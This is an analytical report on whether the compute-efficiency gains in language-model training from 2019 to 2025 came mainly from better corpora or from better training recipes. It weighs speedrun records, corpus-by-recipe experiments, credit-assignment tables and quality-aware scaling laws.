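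That pace also reflects how little work people put in. METR estimates from interviews with two frequent contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour, though it calls the estimate highly uncertain. At that rate, the whole improvement since January 2025 took roughly 1,400 hours, less than a year of full-time work for one person. A large laboratory with hundreds of researchers could presumably have moved faster on the same text.

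### Fewer operations or faster hardware

The rules fix the machine, so better processors cannot explain the falling times. That rule matters because the starting recipe took 90 minutes on eight of NVIDIA's older A100 processors and 45 on eight H100s, according to another copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. But entrants can use the same processors more efficiently. One record came from a new version of the PyTorch library, and another, a 30% gain, came largely from adopting FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for running attention layers efficiently. Other changes reduce the number of training steps. For example, djdumpling and two classmates adjusted the model's attention layers, which let them drop 30 steps and save 0.6 seconds.

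METR cites two analyses of savings since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, which separate the savings from using fewer operations from those from performing operations faster. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speed-up on the same hardware, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and faster attention software. Hans Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost. Both nevertheless find that FLOP efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Whitfill's speed-up averages a factor of about 2.6 a year over seven years, so a large part of it came from performing operations faster.

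Dollar costs also exaggerate the progress in methods, because they include the effect of cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. The calculation compares models by their performance on 22 benchmarks instead of by their loss.

In a separate track of the contest, entrants improve the optimiser and are measured by training steps, so hardware speed doesn't affect the result. Prime Intellect, a company that has run AI agents on this track, gives 3,500 steps as the mark to beat. In its later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best agent needed 2,726 steps, 22% fewer for the same network. This is a compute multiplier of about 1.3 if each step uses the same amount of compute.

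Contestants tune everything to one loss target, one small model and one machine, and some of the gains will not carry over to anything else. Random variation can also look like progress. When METR ran AI agents on the contest, two older models appeared to improve the record, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final code. Still, at least one method from the contest has proved useful elsewhere. Developers later used Muon, an optimiser from the third record, to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

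The FLOP rate of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year is almost the same as the 1.68 that Hernandez and Brown found on ImageNet. If we use it as the control in the data-share formula, with 2.7 times a year as the total rate for language models, about half of the total would come from better data. This calculation uses only language-model rates, but it has two weaknesses. GPT-2 originally trained on WebText, so the rate since 2019 may include some benefit from moving to FineWeb, which would make the data share too low. The contest also measures progress at a small scale and began after the transformer, so it misses the largest gain from methods in Gundlach and colleagues' account, which would make the data share too high. The second error is probably larger for 2012 to 2023, because the arrival of the transformer makes up 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

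## Experiments that change the corpus and hold the recipe fixed

An ImageNet comparison keeps the data constant while the methods change. The reverse control is to train models on different corpora with the same recipe and compute, so any difference between the models comes from the text. This estimates the effect of data directly, without assuming that methods improve equally fast in two fields.

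The hard part of these experiments is scoring the models. Researchers can compare models trained on the same corpus by their loss on held-out text from it, but when the corpora differ, each model's loss on held-out text from its own corpus partly measures how predictable that corpus is. A model trained on repetitive product listings may have a lower loss than one trained on textbooks, even if it can answer far fewer questions. Gundlach and colleagues give this as a reason datasets are hard to compare.

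Even when every model's loss is measured on the same text, the corpus that most resembles that text has an advantage. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 23 versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and tested them on 21 kinds of text, from emails to patents. They fitted a scaling law for each version and ranked the versions by the fitted constants. For the 14 versions made by filtering, the rankings agreed only moderately across test texts, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.46 (1 would mean the same order every time).

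Most comparisons of corpora use scores on capability benchmarks because these scores do not depend on how predictable a corpus is. They are still affected by which questions the benchmark's designers chose.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that varied both the recipe and the corpus. They picked one open training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora. Beren Millidge had proposed a similar test with two years instead of seven. Gundlach and colleagues cite the experiment in the latest revision of their paper as a sign that newer corpora could have a larger impact than older comparisons suggest.

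The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in their optimisers, position encodings, normalisation, activation functions and initial weights. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens and is an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The newest is UltraFineWeb, a far larger set of web text filtered with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model's performance.

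The procedure had four steps:

1. Set five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP.
2. At each budget, try several model sizes and keep the one with the lowest held-out loss. Loss is a fair measure here because the competing models share a corpus.
3. Score the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice.
4. Find the least compute with which a newer recipe or corpus reaches the score of the older one, and divide the older one's compute by it.

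All models used the same tokeniser, batch size and passage length. The table gives the results at 10^19 FLOP. The ranges are plus or minus one standard deviation, and the joint multiplier is the joint yearly factor compounded over six years.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 20 |
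| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 39 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | 18 |

The researchers summarise this as 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from recipes (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data is 1.9 times the gain from recipes.

The newer corpora's size can explain little of the 12-fold gain. At the usual balance of about 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP trains a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has enough text for that without repetition. The gain must therefore come mainly from the newer corpora's content. The experiment doesn't measure how much their extra size would help in a larger training run.

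### The data share depends on the order of credit

Changing both the corpus and the recipe reduced the compute needed by a measured factor of about 15. If the two gains were independent, the factor would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The two gains therefore partly overlap, and the share attributed to data depends on whether the overlap is counted as a gain from the corpus or from the recipe.

| How to assign credit | Factor for data | Factor for recipes | Data share, in logarithms |
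|---|---|---|---|
| Data first, recipes get the rest | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipes first, data gets the rest | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | – | – | 72% |

Multiplying the separate gains and ignoring the joint result would give 66%.

This range is illustrative, because the researchers do not say which corpus they held fixed when they measured the 3.7 or which recipe they held fixed when they measured the 12.0. If both were the 2019 versions, the table is correct. If both were the 2025 versions, the two percentages are the same but belong to the opposite orders. If they used something in between, such as a 2022 corpus, the three published figures are not enough to calculate the share.

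The joint gain is also uncertain. At one standard deviation below the central estimate, it is 11-fold, which is less than the gain from data alone, so crediting data first gives it a share above 100%. At one standard deviation above, the joint gain is 20-fold and data's share ranges from 56% to 83%.

Scale could explain part of the overlap. The newer recipe's 3.7-fold saving applies at 10^19 FLOP, but once the corpus has cut compute by a factor of 12, the model needs only about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the same score. The recipe may save less at that smaller budget. If so, the low joint figure would be another example of a scale-dependent gain, and the recipe and the corpus need not interfere with each other.

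### Do better recipes and better text work independently?

The researchers conclude that the gains from recipe and corpus are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and modeled each score as an average plus one amount for the recipe and one for the corpus. This model explained 88% of the variance in the scores.

This is less at odds with the overlap than it seems, because the equation describes scores at a fixed compute budget, while the multipliers describe the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Gains that add in points correspond to reductions in compute that multiply only if every doubling of compute raises the score by the same amount.

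The 88% is still slightly too high. An equation with 13 adjustable numbers fitted to 49 scores would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were pure noise, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 84%. The grid also has only one training run per combination, so nobody can tell whether the unexplained part is noise or a real interaction. *DataDecide* (2025), a comparison of 25 corpora, repeated even its largest runs with three random seeds to separate chance from differences between the corpora. The curves behind the 12.0 and the 3.7 also use at least three seeds.

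Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, compared their training recipe with one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The comparison used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with each recipe on each of two corpora, C4 and the newer, more heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Recipe | C4 | FineWeb-Edu | Gain from the corpus |
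|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 350 billion tokens | 50.6% | 54.1% | 3.5 points |
| open-sci-ref, 300 billion tokens | 54.8% | 56.7% | 1.9 points |
| Gain from the recipe | 4.2 points | 2.6 points | |

The gains from the corpus and the recipe overlap here too. Changing both raises the score by 6.1 points, less than the 7.7-point sum of the separate gains. The corpus accounts for 3.5 points (57%) of the joint gain if it is changed first and 1.9 points (31%) if the recipe is changed first. These are shares of a score, not of a compute saving, and with a single run in each cell, the difference between 3.5 and 1.9 could be partly chance. Still, the order matters as much here as in the seven-by-seven experiment, at a budget of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, 300 times the largest in that experiment.

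The best evidence for independence comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a testbed in which researchers select text from a shared pool of web pages and train on it with a fixed procedure. *DataComp-LM* found that gains from better settings and gains from better text tended to add up. It also tested two other architectures, one like Google's Gemma and one called Mamba, which is not a transformer. The corpora that did well with the original architecture generally did well with these too. A good corpus is therefore unlikely to suit only one kind of network, although corpora could keep the same ranking across architectures while saving quite different amounts of compute on each.

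### Easy questions and little tuning

Several features of the seven-by-seven experiment could distort the split between data and recipes. In one of two reversals in its results, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored below the older GPT-2 recipe at 10^19 FLOP, even though it did better at smaller budgets and had a lower held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu. The researchers suspect noise in the benchmark, OLMES. If so, a real improvement in a recipe can fail to raise the score at this scale.

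The other reversal is that the Pile, a collection from 22 sources that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored below OpenWebText. The researchers attribute this to such text helping little with general multiple-choice questions in English. The result is probably not due to small scale, because Nezhurina and colleagues also found the Pile in the lower part of their ranking at every model size up to 1.7 billion parameters. The Pile might rank much higher on a benchmark of legal or programming questions.

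The choice of benchmarks can also change which corpus looks better. Nezhurina and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with MixtureVitae, a corpus that includes many instructions and reasoning problems. Their largest models had similar average scores after training on either. But MixtureVitae led by 39% to 26% on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and by 49% to 21% on a test of everyday common sense. On the other nine benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu averaged 64% and MixtureVitae 59%. Testing only on MMLU would therefore make MixtureVitae look far more efficient, while leaving out those two tests would favor FineWeb-Edu.

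Scoring the seven-by-seven experiment by benchmarks probably favours data over recipes, because people who build recent corpora aim to raise benchmark scores, while people who design recipes mostly try to lower loss.

Limited tuning could also hide gains from recipes. The researchers tuned mainly the peak learning rate, and they warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty about recipes. Tuning can improve results substantially. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained a standard 8-billion-parameter Llama-style transformer on a trillion tokens that scored 2.5 points above NVIDIA's baseline with the same data and budget.

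### Does the effect of data last at larger scale?

The two researchers expect that data quality might matter less for larger models. A large model has more capacity to spare for poor text than a small one, and it needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to go through the remainder dozens of times. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) cites similar work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that the value of filtering depends on the compute budget because reusing a small clean dataset gives diminishing returns.

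There is little sign of such a decline up to about 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the results of *DataComp-LM* as showing that most older web corpora are within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The paper's own best corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has a claimed 10-fold gain. This is close to the 12-fold gain measured with far less compute, although the two gains are relative to different starting corpora.

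The factor of three also suggests that data did not improve at a steady rate of 1.51 times a year. Most of the older corpora were nearly interchangeable, and a large part of the gain came with the classifier-filtered corpora released around 2024. An estimate of progress that ends in 2023 would mostly exclude those, so the threefold limit on data gains that Gundlach and colleagues cite is plausible for such a period, even though the gain from 2019 to 2025 is much larger.

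Nezhurina and colleagues used one fixed recipe to train models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of nine corpora, with 300 billion tokens per model. The gaps between corpora widened as the models grew. Part of this may be an artefact, since the smallest models perform at chance on many questions regardless of their training corpus. Most of the corpora kept their rank, but MixtureVitae rose from near the bottom at the smallest size to about level with FineWeb-Edu at the largest. A comparison limited to models of a few hundred million parameters, as the seven-by-seven experiment was, would have underrated MixtureVitae.

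Uncontrolled comparisons at this scale can give much larger numbers. The best model in the same study, trained on a trillion tokens of the Nemotron-CC-HQ corpus, matched Hugging Face's SmolLM2 with about 11 times less compute. The two models differ in both recipe and corpus, so the factor of 11 reflects both, and this comparison can't separate out the data's share.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the largest budget in the seven-by-seven experiment. NVIDIA found that, at this scale, models trained on Nemotron-CC scored 3 points higher than those trained on DCLM's corpus and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Allen-Zhu cites this finding to explain why he chose Nemotron-CC for his own runs, which tested Canon layers, an architectural change that lets each token draw directly on the three tokens before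 it. At the same scale, Canon layers raised the average score on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 points. NVIDIA's average may cover different benchmarks, but the gaps between the three corpora are several times larger than the gain from Canon layers.

But Canon layers also show that a small experiment can miss a gain from methods. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, their benefit was generally not visible in benchmark scores. With a trillion tokens, it appeared in every comparison. At 8 billion parameters, the layers saved about 30% of the training tokens needed for a given MMLU score, a compute multiplier of 1.4. The largest budget in the seven-by-seven experiment was 80 times smaller than the one at which Allen-Zhu could hardly see the difference, so its figure of 3.7 may well omit gains of this kind.

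Nemotron-CC's advantage also required extra compute to train and run the language models that rewrote much of its text. As with distillation, that compute is not counted in the final training run.

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have run a larger version of the seven-by-seven experiment. Separate studies of larger models support a substantial effect of data, but none includes both recipes and corpora from the same series of years. Nobody yet knows whether the gain from recipes catches up with the gain from data at larger budgets.

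### Scaling laws with a term for quality

Subramanyam and colleagues propose a scaling law with a term for the quality of the text, which Ho and colleagues' equation lacks:

L = E + A / N^a + B / (D^b × Q^g)

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Q is the quality of the corpus, from just above 0 to 1, and the exponent g determines how much quality matters. Setting the data terms of two corpora equal shows how many clean tokens a poorer corpus is worth:

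effective tokens = D × Q^(g/b)

To estimate the exponents for language modelling, they deliberately damaged text from C4, replacing half the tokens with random ones in up to half of the passages. Q was the fraction of passages left intact. They trained a small transformer on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, three times each. They did the same for translation, but blanked out tokens instead of randomizing them.

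For language modelling, the fitted values of b and g are both 0.40, so a corpus with Q at one half is worth about half as many clean tokens. For translation, b is 0.25 and g is 0.17, so the same corpus would be worth 62% of its size. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality in both tasks because g is below one. But by their own equation, how fast it falls depends on the ratio g/b, which is almost exactly one for language modelling.

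Removing this kind of noise cannot plausibly explain a 12-fold gain. Under the fitted law, a gain that large would require more than 90% of the passages in OpenWebText to be damaged, and its makers had already filtered it by Reddit votes. This is only a rough check, because the law describes loss rather than benchmark scores and 90% is far outside the range of the experiment. Still, it suggests that newer corpora improved mostly by including more text useful for the benchmarks, with a smaller contribution from cleaning.

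Adding a term Q for data quality to a fit of published models could in principle separate the effect of data from the effect of methods. Someone would first have to assign a value of Q to each model's training corpus. This is simple when a researcher has added noise to the corpus, but very hard for a historical web crawl, where quality depends on what the model is for.

A single number may not be enough to describe a corpus's effect. Ardalani and colleagues trained over 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting changed every constant in the scaling law, including the exponents. The curves for different corpora often cross, so which corpus is better can depend on the compute budget. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also differed between corpora by a factor of up to 182 at the same compute. Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison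 uses one model size for every corpus, so it could put some corpora at a disadvantage. The seven-by-seven experiment mostly avoids this problem because the model size was chosen separately.

Ardalani and colleagues also report enormous savings from removing duplicates. Deleting exact copies left 83% of the text and cut the compute needed 100-fold, by their estimate. Deleting near-copies as well cut it 300-fold. These figures deserve little weight:

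- They come from fitted curves that the paper extends far beyond any training run.
- Near-copy removal supposedly needs 10 times less compute than exact removal, which would make the total saving 1,000-fold, not 300-fold.
- The published constants imply a loss of about 7 for a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text before duplicates are removed. Gundlach and colleagues' transformer of 3.6 million parameters reached 5.3, on different text.

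The finding that data can change the exponents is more credible than the size of these savings. If it holds, the gain from data depends on scale, as the transformer's advantage does, so data's share of progress has no single value even for a fixed pair of corpora.

### Recipe progress beside the ImageNet rate

The recipe gain of 1.24 times a year is much slower than the 1.68 that Hernandez and Brown found on ImageNet. Both rates exclude better data, but they differ in almost everything else:

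| | ImageNet | Language recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2012 to 2019 | 2019 to 2025 |
| Starting point | AlexNet | GPT-2, already a transformer |
| Newer methods compared | The most efficient of 15 | One representative recipe per year |
| Measure | Accuracy on one image test | Average of ten text benchmarks |
| Total gain | 44 times | 3.7 times |

The comparison depends heavily on the starting point. The ImageNet period includes residual connections and batch normalisation, while the language period begins after the transformer, the largest single advance in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The selection of methods also favours ImageNet, because EfficientNet's designers sought efficiency and OLMo 2's developers wanted a recipe that would remain stable in long, expensive training runs. The two researchers argue that such stability was the main contribution of recent work on models because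 it made larger amounts of compute usable. A comparison of small models does not measure that benefit.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a closer comparison than ImageNet because it also starts from GPT-2 and uses small language models. Analyses that METR cites estimate that its FLOP efficiency has improved 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since 2019, which would be 17 to 24 times over six years, compared with 3.7. Even allowing for the contest's narrow target and its change of corpus, the difference suggests that the gain of 1.24 times a year reflects the general-purpose recipes that developers published, and that intensive tuning on a fixed corpus could achieve much more.

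These results can be used to directly test the formula that infers the data share from the ImageNet rate. The total rate in the seven-by-seven experiment is 1.57 times a year, which is below ImageNet's 1.68, so the formula gives a data share of −15%. The experiment gives 52% to 92%. The formula fails here because it assumes that language recipes improved as fast as ImageNet methods, when they improved only 41% as fast on a logarithmic scale.

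The experiment does not explain the higher published rates for language models. Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7 times a year would compound to nearly 400 times over six years, whereas the experiment measured a joint gain of 15 times. The two researchers attribute the difference to gains that appear only at larger scale, to the benchmarks, and to improvements they left out, such as better tokenisers. They also left out synthetic data and text written by experts, which could raise the contribution of data, so the gap should not be attributed to methods by default.
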